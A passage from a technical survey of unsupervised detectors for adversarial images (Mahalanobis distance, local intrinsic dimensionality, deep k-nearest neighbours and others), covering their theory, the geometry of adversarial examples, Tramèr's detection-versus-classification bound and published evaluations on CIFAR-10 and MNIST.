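The matrix $\Sigma^{-1}$ rescales each direction by how much the clean data vary in it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. A shift of 2 in the first feature gives a squared distance of $2^2/2^2 = 1$. A shift of 1 in the second gives $1^2/0.2^2 = 25$, although it is half as long. The score can therefore detect an attack that shifts the features slightly in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, cite a conjecture that these low-variance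 directions explain why Mahalanobis detectors work.

Why should the features of a class form a Gaussian cloud? Lee and colleagues start from a known link with the softmax function. If every class is Gaussian with the same covariance, the log-density of class $c$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\varphi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\varphi - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c + \text{constant}.$$

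The first term is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the class probabilities. The rest is linear in $\varphi$, which is what a softmax output layer computes. They conclude that the features of a trained network might follow such Gaussians too.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because many other distributions give the same output layer. A softmax layer only fixes how likely the classes are relative to each other. The term that makes the density fall off far from all the classes cancels out, and a detector needs that term. Lee and colleagues also found that choosing the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as the original softmax classifier, but this too only compares the classes with each other.

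*Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that the classes share a covariance matrix because there are usually too few examples per class to fit a separate one for each. With 2,048 features, a class's covariance matrix would have about 2.1 million distinct entries, and it couldn't be inverted if it were estimated from fewer than 2,049 images.

The detector can't adapt to a compact class because all classes share the same matrix. On the line, the shared variance is 0.63. The query at 0.6 has a squared distance from its class mean, divided by this variance, of only 0.32, compared with 3.6 for the clean point at 8 and 9.9 for the query at 9. With separate variances (0.0125 and 1.25), the query at 0.6 scores 16.2 and the query at 9 scores 5.0, so the query at 0.6 ranks higher, as it does with LOF.

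Separate matrices would still not help with a class whose features have a gap in the middle. If half of a class's features lie at −1 and half at +1, the mean is 0 and the variance is 1. An adversarial input at 0 then gets the best possible score, although no clean input is near it. LOF and the distance to the k-th neighbour can detect an input in such a gap.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before scoring an input at a layer, they change its pixels slightly in the direction that raises $M(x)$, because this tends to separate clean inputs from abnormal ones more clearly. They also take a weighted sum of the scores from many layers. As *Pulling Back the Curtain* (2025) points out, they set the weights by training a logistic regression (a simple classifier that learns one weight per score) on examples that include attacks.

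The Mahalanobis score requires less memory and computation than LOF. For the CIFAR-10 features described earlier, the matrix takes up about 17 megabytes, compared with 410 for the stored features that LOF requires. Scoring an image takes about 4 million multiplications instead of 100 million.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) argues that density is the wrong thing to measure. Its example compares a normal point and an adversarial point, each with 50 close neighbours. Both points have a mean neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, so neither score distinguishes them. But the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

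LID measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If points fill a flat surface evenly, doubling the radius of a circle gives four times as many points. In three dimensions, doubling the radius of a ball gives eight times as many, and in $m$ dimensions $2^m$ times as many, so we can calculate the dimension from the growth. If an input has 10 neighbours within a distance of 1 and 40 within a distance of 2, the dimension is $\ln 4/\ln 2 = 2$. If it instead has 320 within a distance of 2, the dimension is 5.

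Formally, let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random clean input lies within distance $r$ of $x$. The LID at distance $r$ is

$$\mathrm{LID}_F(r) = \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},$$

and the LID of $x$ is the limit as $r$ shrinks to zero. Since $F$ is unknown, Ma and colleagues estimate the LID from the distances $r_1, \dots, r_k$ to the k nearest neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x) = -\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}.$$

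The estimate can distinguish two inputs that are equally far from their fourth neighbour, which a score based only on that distance can't do. If the first input has neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the logarithms of 1/4, 2/4, 3/4 and 4/4 are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0. They average −0.592, so the estimate is 1/0.592, or about 1.7. If the second has neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms of those distances divided by 4 are −0.163, −0.105, −0.051 and 0. They average −0.080, so the estimate is about 12.5.

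The second estimate is higher because the neighbours are bunched together near the maximum distance, as they would be in a high-dimensional space. Halving a ball's radius leaves a quarter of its area in two dimensions, but only about a thousandth of its volume in ten. Multiplying all the distances by the same number leaves the estimate unchanged, as it does with LOF. Unlike LOF, LID uses only the input's own distances, so an input can score high even when high values are normal for its neighbours. If one class of clean images can vary in many more ways than another, a single threshold will produce most of its false alarms in that class.

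Ma and colleagues expect adversarial inputs to have a high LID for two reasons. An attack can change every pixel, so the altered image is likely to lie outside the low-dimensional region that clean images occupy. Its neighbours are also likely to come from several classes, and together they span more dimensions than neighbours from a single class would.

Neither reason holds if an attack moves the features well into the wrong class. The neighbours then all come from that class, and if their distances have the usual spread, the LID is normal. High-confidence attacks are designed to go further into the wrong class, and Ma and colleagues left them for future work. Chance can also hide an attack, because one very close reference point can outweigh the others. If the first input above had a neighbour at 0.1 instead of 1, its estimate would fall from 1.7 to 0.9.

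To save time, Ma and colleagues compared each input with a random batch of 100 clean images, usually with $k = 20$. Using so few images changes what the score measures, because a random batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images contains about 10 from each class, so the 20 nearest neighbours of any clean or adversarial image will normally include at least two classes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is unstable at this batch size, and report that batches of 1,000 can improve detection. Even in ideal conditions, an estimate from 20 neighbours has a random error of about a fifth of its value.

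The published detector computes the LID at every layer (26 layers on CIFAR-10) and trains a logistic regression on clean, noisy and adversarial images.

### Whether the neighbours share the predicted label

An adversarial example has the wrong label, and its neighbours may reveal this even when it isn't far away from them. Carrara, Falchi and colleagues, in *Adversarial image detection in deep neural networks*, find the k nearest training images at one layer and compute the share that have the label the network predicted:

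$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\,\mathbf{1}\{c_i = c_x\}}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i}.$$

Here $c_x$ is the predicted label, $c_i$ is the label of the $i$-th neighbour, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_i$ can all be 1, or they can be $1/i$ or one over the squared distance, which gives closer neighbours more influence. Suppose the network predicts "airplane", the nearest neighbour is an airplane at distance 1, and the next three are trucks at distance 2. The score is 0.25 with equal weights, 0.48 with rank weights and 0.57 with distance weights, so each weighting needs its own threshold.

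Carrara and colleagues assume that an attack changes the final label more than it changes the features at earlier layers. They assume this because the attacks they consider target only the output, and because an adversarial image still looks like the original, so features that are good for measuring visual similarity should place it near the original class. The first reason does not hold if an attacker targets the features.

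Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, check the labels at every layer. For each possible label $j$, they count the neighbours that disagree with it:

$$\alpha(x, j) = \sum_{\lambda} \left|\{i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j\}\right|,$$

where $\Omega_\lambda$ is the list of the neighbours' labels at layer $\lambda$. They then compare this count with the counts for a calibration set $A$, made up of clean, labelled images that were held out from training and scored with their true labels:

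$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x, j)\}|}{|A|}.$$

The method predicts the label with the highest $p_j$ and uses that value as the prediction's credibility. Low credibility means that few clean images have as many disagreeing neighbours.

For example, suppose an attack makes a truck look like an airplane to a network with four layers, and the method uses 75 neighbours at each layer, as Papernot and McDaniel did. The numbers of neighbours might be as follows:

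| Layer | Airplanes | Trucks | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 3 | 55 | 15 | 5 |
| 4 | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 155 | 130 | 15 |

Of the 300 neighbours, 145 disagree with "airplane" and 170 disagree with "truck", so the method predicts "airplane". If 15 of 750 calibration images have 145 or more disagreeing neighbours, the credibility is 2%, even though the last layer alone would have given no sign of a problem.

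As the example shows, the prediction is the most common label among all the neighbours, which may differ from the network's own answer. *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (2019) therefore describes credibility in terms of the neighbours outside the majority class. Replacing the network's answer changes accuracy only slightly. Papernot and McDaniel report 99.1% instead of 99.2% on MNIST, and slightly higher accuracy than the network on photographs of house numbers and traffic signs. A defender who wants to keep the network's answer can use $p_j$ for that label instead.

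Credibility also makes it easy to set a threshold. If new clean inputs resemble the calibration images, the $p_j$ of the true label falls below 5% for only about 5% of them. Credibility is never lower than the true label's $p_j$, so flagging inputs with credibility below 5% gives a false positive rate of about 5% at most.

Papernot and McDaniel argue that a misclassified image must start out in the correct class and cross to the wrong one at some layer, so the labels of its nearest neighbours should change too. This argument is more convincing for digits than for varied photographs, where the nearest images in the first layers may share colours or a background with the input but show something else. Clean images would then also have many neighbours from other classes at those layers, and a change of class would be harder to notice.

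*Deep Latent Defence* (Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) tested a variant and found that deeper layers helped less, because an adversarial input looks more and more like its target class as it passes through the network. They used only the first two or three layers, each with an extra network trained to group images by class, and left misclassified training images out of the reference set. However, they trained these extra networks on adversarial examples, so their version isn't unsupervised.

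Label agreement ignores how far away the neighbours are. On the line, a query at 100 has only members of the loose class among its four nearest neighbours, so the agreement is perfect even though its LOF with $k = 2$ is about 62. Weighting by distance doesn't help, because only the relative distances of the neighbours affect the result. In practice, unusual inputs often do have neighbours with mixed labels, though the method doesn't guarantee this. For example, Papernot and McDaniel measured a credibility below 10% for geometrically altered images and for images from classes outside the training data. An attack also escapes detection if it makes the features resemble the wrong class from the first layers on.

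The method needs a lot of memory and computation because it keeps the features of every training image at every layer, and the early layers can have tens of thousands of features. Papernot and McDaniel use locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar vectors into the same bins, so a search only has to check a few bins.

### Isolation forests and one-class support vector machines

An isolation forest splits the clean data at random values of random features until each point is on its own. Unusual inputs tend to be separated after fewer splits. If $E(h(x))$ is the average number of splits over many such trees, each built from $n$ points, the score is $2^{-E(h(x))/c(n)}$, where $c(n) = 2H(n-1) - 2(n-1)/n$ is the expected number of splits and $H(k) \approx \ln k + 0.5772$. An input separated after the expected number of splits scores 0.5, and one separated after half that number scores 0.71.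 *Nowhere to Hide* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) fits a forest to two numbers per clean image: a small network's error in reconstructing the image, and the change in the classifier's output when the reconstruction replaces the image. Because each split uses one feature, a forest can miss an input whose features are unusual only in combination.

A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the clean data. Its score, $\sum_s \alpha_s \exp(-\gamma\|\varphi(x) - s\|^2) - \rho$, resembles a kernel density with weights $\alpha_s$ on a subset of the reference points, the support vectors $s$, minus a threshold $\rho$. Because $\gamma$ sets the width of every bump, the score has the same difficulty with classes of different density. Craighero and colleagues first rescale the features so that low-variance directions count as much as the others, and they use labelled attacks to choose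 the settings.

### How the scores compare with local outlier factor

No single score covers all of these cases. Craighero and colleagues compared a one-class support vector machine with a Mahalanobis detector and found that each detected a substantial number of adversarial examples that the other missed. The resource requirements in the table are for one new image at one layer, with the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images as the clean data.

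| Score | Locality | Use of labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | Compares an input's density with that of its neighbours | None required | 50,000 distances; all features stored |
| Kernel density | One bandwidth for all regions | Selects images of the predicted class | 5,000 distances; all features stored |
| Distance to the k-th neighbour | Nearby points, but one distance scale for all regions | None required | 50,000 distances; all features stored |
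| Mahalanobis distance | One mean per class and one shared covariance | Required for the class means | One matrix multiplication; means and matrix stored |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Pattern of the input's own neighbour distances, at any scale | None required for the score | 100 distances with a batch of 100 |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | Labels of nearby points, whatever their distance | Essential to the score | A neighbour search, shortened by hashing; repeated at every layer |
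| Isolation forest | Random splits across the whole dataset | None required | A few comparisons per tree; only the trees stored |
| One-class support vector machine | One bump width for all regions | None required | One distance per support vector; slow to fit on large datasets |

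## Mathematical results on density, distance and detection

All of these scores rely on the assumption that an attack moves an image, or its features, to a place where clean data are sparse or absent. Some mathematical arguments support this assumption, and others limit what a detector can gain from it. Another result compares how hard it is to detect adversarial examples with how hard it is to classify them correctly.

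### Whether adversarial examples leave the data surface

Most possible arrays of pixel values look like static. The few that look like cats differ from each other in relatively few ways, so clean images should occupy a thin, curved surface (the data manifold) inside the space of all images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the natural images of a CIFAR-10 class have about 20 dimensions, in a pixel space of 3,072. A perturbation in a random direction would then have less than 1% of its squared length along the surface, so it would move an image off the surface almost at a right angle.

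Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) apply this to attacks in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. A low-dimensional surface has many directions leading off it, and a decision boundary that separates the classes well on the surface can still be wrong just beside it. To measure how far the problem extends, Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it belonged to a chosen class. The region they sampled had about 3,060 dimensions, so it nearly filled pixel space. A photograph of a truck is therefore likely to have a point nearby that the network confidently labels "cat", even though no clean image of a cat is near it.

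In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the claim on a dataset whose surface they knew exactly. They took the letters A to J from 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them by known amounts. When they searched for the point on the surface closest to each adversarial image, it was almost always the original image. Its distance from the adversarial image was almost exactly the size of the perturbation, as it would be if the attack had moved the image at a right angle to the surface. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger dataset related to MNIST, where they had to approximate the surface from each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

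In theory, as Ma and colleagues argue, leaving the surface raises an image's LID from the dimension of the surface to that of the surrounding region of adversarial images. A detector can't measure the dimension of that region, because its reference set contains no adversarial examples. It can only measure how the number of clean points grows with distance from the adversarial image. Suppose that the clean data fill an $m$-dimensional flat surface evenly and that the adversarial image lies at a height $h$ above it. The clean points within a distance $r$ of the image are those within $\sqrt{r^2 - h^2}$ of the point directly below it, so their number is proportional to $(r^2 - h^2)^{m/2}$. The LID at distance $r$ is then

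$$\mathrm{LID}(r) = \frac{m}{1 - h^2/r^2}.$$

With $m = 20$, the LID is 20.2 if the perturbation is a tenth of the distance to the neighbours, 26.7 if it is half that distance, and 105 if it is nine tenths. In the first case, the perturbation also increases the distance to the neighbours by only about 0.5%. An adversarial image can therefore be completely off the surface and still score like a clean one, unless the spacing between reference images is about as small as the perturbation.

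Neighbours from several classes could still raise the LID. Ma and colleagues expect adversarial images to have such neighbours, because an image surrounded mostly by points from its own surface would probably not be adversarial. This is doubtful in pixel space, where a tiny perturbation barely changes an image's neighbours. It is more plausible in feature space, because the network has to turn the small change in pixels into a change large enough to flip the label.

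There is some evidence that features leave the surface too. *GeoDetect* (2026) examines the embeddings (final features) of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and finds that the embeddings of attacked images have more of their energy in directions that clean embeddings rarely use. This supports the off-surface claim for the attacks tested, but an attacker could choose a perturbation that avoids those directions.

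### Errors on the surface itself

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies classifiers that label points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The points are spread evenly over each sphere, so no part of a sphere is denser than any other.

Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network on 50 million points and found no errors among 20 million new ones. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, rescaling the point to its original radius after every step to keep it on its sphere. The attack found errors, and those on the inner sphere were on average 0.18 from their random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points there were 1.25 apart.

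A theorem in the paper explains how errors can be so rare and yet so close. If a model has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. The proof relies on a known result about spheres: for an error set of a given size, the arrangement that keeps the average point farthest away is a cap, which is the part of the sphere beyond a flat cut. When $n = 500$, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or about 0.045. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins 2.33 standard deviations from the middle, at about 0.10. Most points have a coordinate close to zero in the cap's direction, so the cap is only about 0.10 away from a typical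 point. Even with an error rate of one in ten million, the distance would be only about 0.23.

A misclassified point on the sphere has the same surrounding density, typical distances to its neighbours and LID as any other point, so none of the scores can distinguish it when applied to the raw inputs. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example".

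That conclusion is too strong even for the spheres. A detector could find every error by comparing a point's radius with the network's answer. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gets a similar result from neighbours alone. Two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, and two on the outer sphere about 1.84. If a graph links all points closer than a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points are connected to each other and the outer points are isolated. The density around a misclassified point is normal, but its neighbours still show which sphere it is on, so a detector could catch the error by comparing them with the predicted label.

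Real images differ from the spheres in dimension. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins about 0.5 from a typical point, five times as far as in 500 dimensions. When Gilmer and colleagues trained the same kind of network in fewer than 100 dimensions, their attack stopped finding errors. For MNIST, they constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the data but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so geometry didn't force its errors to be that close. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise describes the sphere bound as a warning about geometry that probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

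Stutz and colleagues looked for on-surface errors in real images. For each class, they trained a generative model that turns a short list of numbers into an image. Their attack changed those numbers instead of the pixels, so the altered images stayed close to the class's surface. For example, the attack might remove the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These adversarial examples were much harder to find than ordinary ones, and the attack's success rate fell along with the test error as the training set grew. Stutz and colleagues concluded that on-surface adversarial examples are generalization errors, meaning mistakes that a classifier makes on new clean data.

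An attacker who stays on the surface can therefore evade a density score, but only by using plausible images that the classifier already gets wrong. How much this restricts the attacker depends on the dimension of the surface. In the 500-dimensional example, almost every point was close to an error, even though the error rate was too low to measure.

### Density depends on the coordinates

Even a detector that knew the exact density of the clean data could rank inputs badly. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, start from the premise that whether an object is unusual shouldn't depend on how a computer encodes it. If a map $f$ is invertible, $f(x)$ contains the same information as $x$, so with unlimited data a detector should reach the same verdict on both. But the density changes:

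$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|\det \partial f/\partial x|}.$$

The denominator measures how much the map stretches space around $x$. Stretching a region lowers its density, and compressing it raises it.

For example, suppose a feature $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$. Low values are rare, and a density detector with a 1% false positive rate flags everything below 0.1. Replace $x$ with its own cumulative distribution, $z = x^2$, which is the share of the data below $x$, and the density becomes $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere. Density no longer distinguishes any value from the others, but no information is lost, because $x$ is the square root of $z$. The same method works with several features if the first is transformed through its cumulative distribution, the second through its cumulative distribution given the first, and so on.

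Le Lan and Dinh also prove that a suitable map can give the points almost any densities, including ones that reverse the original ranking. In two or more dimensions, a continuous invertible map can swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. So even if a network's features were exactly Gaussian, the inputs that a Mahalanobis detector finds far from the mean would not necessarily be the unusual ones.

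One of their examples is an image made up almost entirely of very dark pixels, with a few white ones. The white pixels stand out to a person. However, the dark pixels are spread over 1,000 times as much colour space, so if they are also 1,000 times as common, both groups have the same density. The only pixels with a low density are those of one particular dark grey, which a person would hardly notice. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but the densities match only if it is $1/1001$.)

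The scores from the previous section differ in how sensitive they are to the choice of coordinates. Kernel density and the distance to the k-th neighbour change with any uneven stretching. The Mahalanobis distance stays the same under an invertible linear map if the detector recomputes the mean and covariance, but it can change under a nonlinear map. The theoretical LID stays the same under any smooth invertible map, because such maps preserve dimension.

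Local outlier factor (LOF) compares densities only within a neighbourhood, so it is largely unaffected by a stretch of the space that is the same in all directions and varies slowly from place to place. With unlimited data, however, the neighbours would be so close that their density almost matched the input's own, and LOF would approach 1 wherever the density was smooth and positive. The score is useful only because reference sets are finite and clean data have gaps and edges.

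One reply is to use a ratio of two densities, one for clean data and one for a background of possible anomalies. The stretching factor appears in both and cancels. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this approach but note that it requires specifying the background distribution. For adversarial examples, that means guessing what attacks look like, which unsupervised detectors are meant to avoid.

Another reply relies on the off-surface claim. Le Lan and Dinh's proofs assume that the clean data have a positive density everywhere. If the data instead lie exactly on a thin surface, an invertible map can bend the surface but can't move an outside point onto it, so whether an image is off the surface wouldn't depend on the coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even the slightest Gaussian noise in the data makes the density positive everywhere. Real images contain noise, so a detector has to compare an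 input's distance from the surface with the usual noise, and that distance depends on the coordinates.

In practice, designers choose features because they expect them to place similar images close together, which is mathematically possible. But a network learns its features to separate the classes, so low density in those features does not necessarily indicate an attack.

### Distances in high dimensions

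Suppose each clean input has 512 independent features, each following a standard Gaussian (mean 0 and variance 1). The difference between two random inputs has a variance of 2 in each feature, so their squared distance averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of 64. The distance is therefore about 32, with a standard deviation of about 1. In two dimensions, the average distance is 1.8 and the standard deviation is 0.9. The standard deviation falls from about half of the average distance in two dimensions to about 3% in 512, because the average distance grows while the standard deviation barely changes.

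*Interpreting the Curse of Dimensionality from Distance Concentration and Manifold Effect* (2024) notes that this concentration makes similar points harder to tell from dissimilar ones and severely weakens nearest-neighbour classifiers. With 50,000 reference points in 512 dimensions, the nearest neighbour of a typical input is about 28.5 away, only 11% closer than the average point. Concentration also affects outlier scores based on these distances. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023) lists it among the problems of high-dimensional outlier detection, along with irrelevant features and "hubness", the tendency of a few points to be neighbours of very many others. *CFOF* (2019) introduces an outlier score designed to resist concentration.

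Whether the concentration of distances hides an attack depends on how many features the attack changes. Suppose an attack shifts 10 of the 512 features by 1.6 standard deviations each, a total displacement of about 5. The typical distance to a clean point rises from 32 to 32.4, which is hard to notice because the typical distance varies by about 0.5 from one clean input to another. If the attack instead shifts all 512 features by half a standard deviation, the typical distance rises to 33.9. This increase is nearly four times the normal variation because the many small shifts add up, while the random differences between clean inputs mostly average out.

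In high dimensions, a point can also have high density without being typical of the data. The density of a standard Gaussian is highest at its centre, but in 512 dimensions nearly all the data lie about 22.6 from the centre. An input placed at the centre is closer to the clean points (22.6) than they are to each other (32), so detectors that use density, neighbour distance or Mahalanobis distance score it as extremely normal, although clean data practically never appear there. Local outlier factor also misses it, because its smoothing raises the short distances to the neighbours' own k-distances, giving a score of about 1, which is typical of an inlier. A detector could flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, but Le Lan and Dinh show that a change of coordinates can defeat this test too.

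The main reply to the concentration argument is that the 512 features of a real network are not independent. Concentration depends on the intrinsic dimension, the number of ways the data actually vary. If 20 independent Gaussian factors determined all 512 features while preserving distances, the average distance would be about 6.2, and the nearest of 50,000 points would be about 3 away, roughly half the average. A displacement of 5 at a right angle to the data would then increase the nearest distance from 3 to 5.8. With 512 independent features, a displacement of the same length increases the nearest distance by only about 0.4.

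Salvatore and colleagues' estimate of 20 dimensions is for pixels, but it also bears on features. A ReLU network can fold or flatten a surface but can't raise its dimension, so the features of clean images can't have a higher intrinsic dimension than the images. This argument has two weaknesses. The estimation method gives too low a dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the true dimension. Also, small random variations in hundreds of other features add up in the distance and can hide a displacement.

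### Detecting is nearly as hard as classifying

The arguments so far concern particular scores, but Tramèr (2021) proves a result about every detector in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*.

He treats the classifier and the detector as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on a clean image $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it gives $x$ its correct label $y$ and, for every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either returns $y$ or rejects. Tramèr shows how to turn such a system into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given an input $\hat{x}$, which may be perturbed, the new classifier does the following:

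1. It runs the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector returns a label, the classifier returns the same label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label.
3. If there is no such image, it guesses.

To prove this, suppose that the detector is robust on $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ and that $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the label must be $y$. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search must find an image, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts it. Any image the search finds is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$, and therefore within $\varepsilon$ of $x$ by the triangle inequality. The detector accepted that image, so its label is $y$. The new classifier is therefore correct everywhere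 within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$.

Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. He also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled image within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If $\hat{x}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, the midpoint between them is within $\varepsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint $y$, so the detector either returns $y$ for $\hat{x}$ or rejects it. This detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust.

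The theorem provides a check on published claims. A detector's robust accuracy is at least 100% minus its false positive rate, its rate of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate. For example, Raghuram and colleagues (2021) reported a CIFAR-10 detector with a 20% false positive rate, a 19% rate of missed attacks and a 5% classifier error rate for attacks of $L_2$ size 4, so its robust accuracy would be at least 56%. The theorem then implies that some classifier has at least 56% accuracy against attacks of size 2. The best classifier that Tramèr knew of had 10% accuracy against attacks of that size.

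He applied the check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. Three of the 12 use scores described in the previous section:

| Score | Dataset and attack size | Implied accuracy at half that size | Best known classifier at half that size (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, $L_2$ 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
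| Kernel density | CIFAR-10, $L_2$ 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

Tramèr considers it more likely that the detection claims are wrong than that a dozen papers contain an unrecognized breakthrough in classification. Most of these papers had tested only fixed attacks, and he treats their results as approximations to the worst case. The theorem doesn't apply to papers that claim only to detect the attacks they name. *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* (2020), for instance, proves that the Carlini-Wagner attack becomes perfectly detectable as the number of iterations grows. The detector attacks each input a second time, which can work because the first attack leaves an image just across the decision boundary. The paper leaves the attack's confidence setting for future work, and the proof doesn't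 cover other attacks.

Results for certified defences, whose robustness is mathematically proven, fit the factor of two well. Tramèr cites a classifier with 39% certified accuracy against $L_\infty$ attacks of size 4/255 and a detector with 37% against attacks of size 8/255. The figures are 33% for a classifier at 8/255 and 32% for a detector at 16/255.

The weak point of the argument is the search in the second step. For a neural network, finding an accepted image within a given distance is an intractable optimization problem, so no one can run the new classifier in practice. A good detector could therefore exist even if every practical classifier remained fragile. Tramèr doubts that this gap helps much, because his construction needs no additional training data and the evidence he cites suggests that data limits robust classifiers more than computation does. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training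 already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the training images but lacks robustness on new ones.

In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025), Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss construct a task on which a defender who does extra computation after seeing the input can withstand attacks that defeat every fixed model trained with the same resources. The proof relies on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is an artificial one in which each question can have many valid answers. The result means that Tramèr's doubt can't be turned into a general theorem, but it doesn't show that extra computation would help with classifying images.

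The proof also requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, and Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches (visible stickers placed on part of an image) doesn't. His definition of robustness also lets a detector reject any perturbed image without penalty, so a system that rejected every image with slight camera noise could count as perfectly robust but be useless in practice. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) therefore adds a penalty for rejecting perturbed inputs, and this penalty can depend on the size of the perturbation.

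## Tests with attacks that ignore the detector

Tramèr's theorem concerns the strongest possible attack, but most published tests are much easier to pass. In a zero-knowledge test, researchers run a standard attack against the classifier alone and count how many of the resulting images the detector flags. Published results range from almost perfect detection to no better than guessing, and much of the difference comes from how researchers set up the tests.

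### Local intrinsic dimensionality on images

In 2018, Ma and colleagues tested their LID detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. They trained a network for each dataset, discarded the test images it misclassified, and used 80% of the rest to train the detector and 20% to test it. For every clean image, they made an adversarial version and a version with random noise of the same size. The detector had to separate the adversarial images from both other groups, so it couldn't succeed by flagging every altered image.

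Ma and colleagues used five attacks with default settings. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, the AUROC was 0.992 on MNIST, 0.989 on CIFAR-10 and 0.976 on SVHN. The CIFAR-10 results varied much more across the other attacks:

| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Mean $L_2$ size | Kernel density, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on the same attack | LID, trained on fast gradient images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
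| Fast gradient | 2.74 | 0.649 | 0.824 | 0.824 |
| Basic iterative, stopping when the label changes | 0.48 | 0.684 | 0.825 | 0.823 |
| Basic iterative, 50 steps | 3.39 | 0.987 | 0.998 | 0.916 |
| Saliency map (large changes to a few pixels) | 3.64 | 0.858 | 0.959 | 0.899 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.37 | 0.914 | 0.989 | 0.933 |

None of these detectors is unsupervised, and Ma and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that gave the highest AUROC averaged over all the attacks. The results for detectors trained and tested on the same attack therefore apply to a defender who already has examples of it. Training only on fast gradient images is closer to facing an unforeseen attack, and it lowers the AUROC for Carlini-Wagner images from 0.989 to 0.933.

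Training on one attack can also make a detector systematically wrong about another. Ma and colleagues trained a detector on fast gradient images using dropout uncertainty, the score that Feinman and colleagues had added to kernel density. Against the 50-step attack, the detector's AUROC was 0.027, meaning it almost always ranked adversarial images as more normal than clean ones. Images from this attack had lower uncertainty than clean images, whereas images from the other attacks had higher uncertainty. Ma and colleagues suggest that 50 steps take an image well past the decision boundary, where switching off random units hardly changes the network's output. A logistic regression can learn either direction from examples, but the designer of an unsupervised detector has to choose one in advance.

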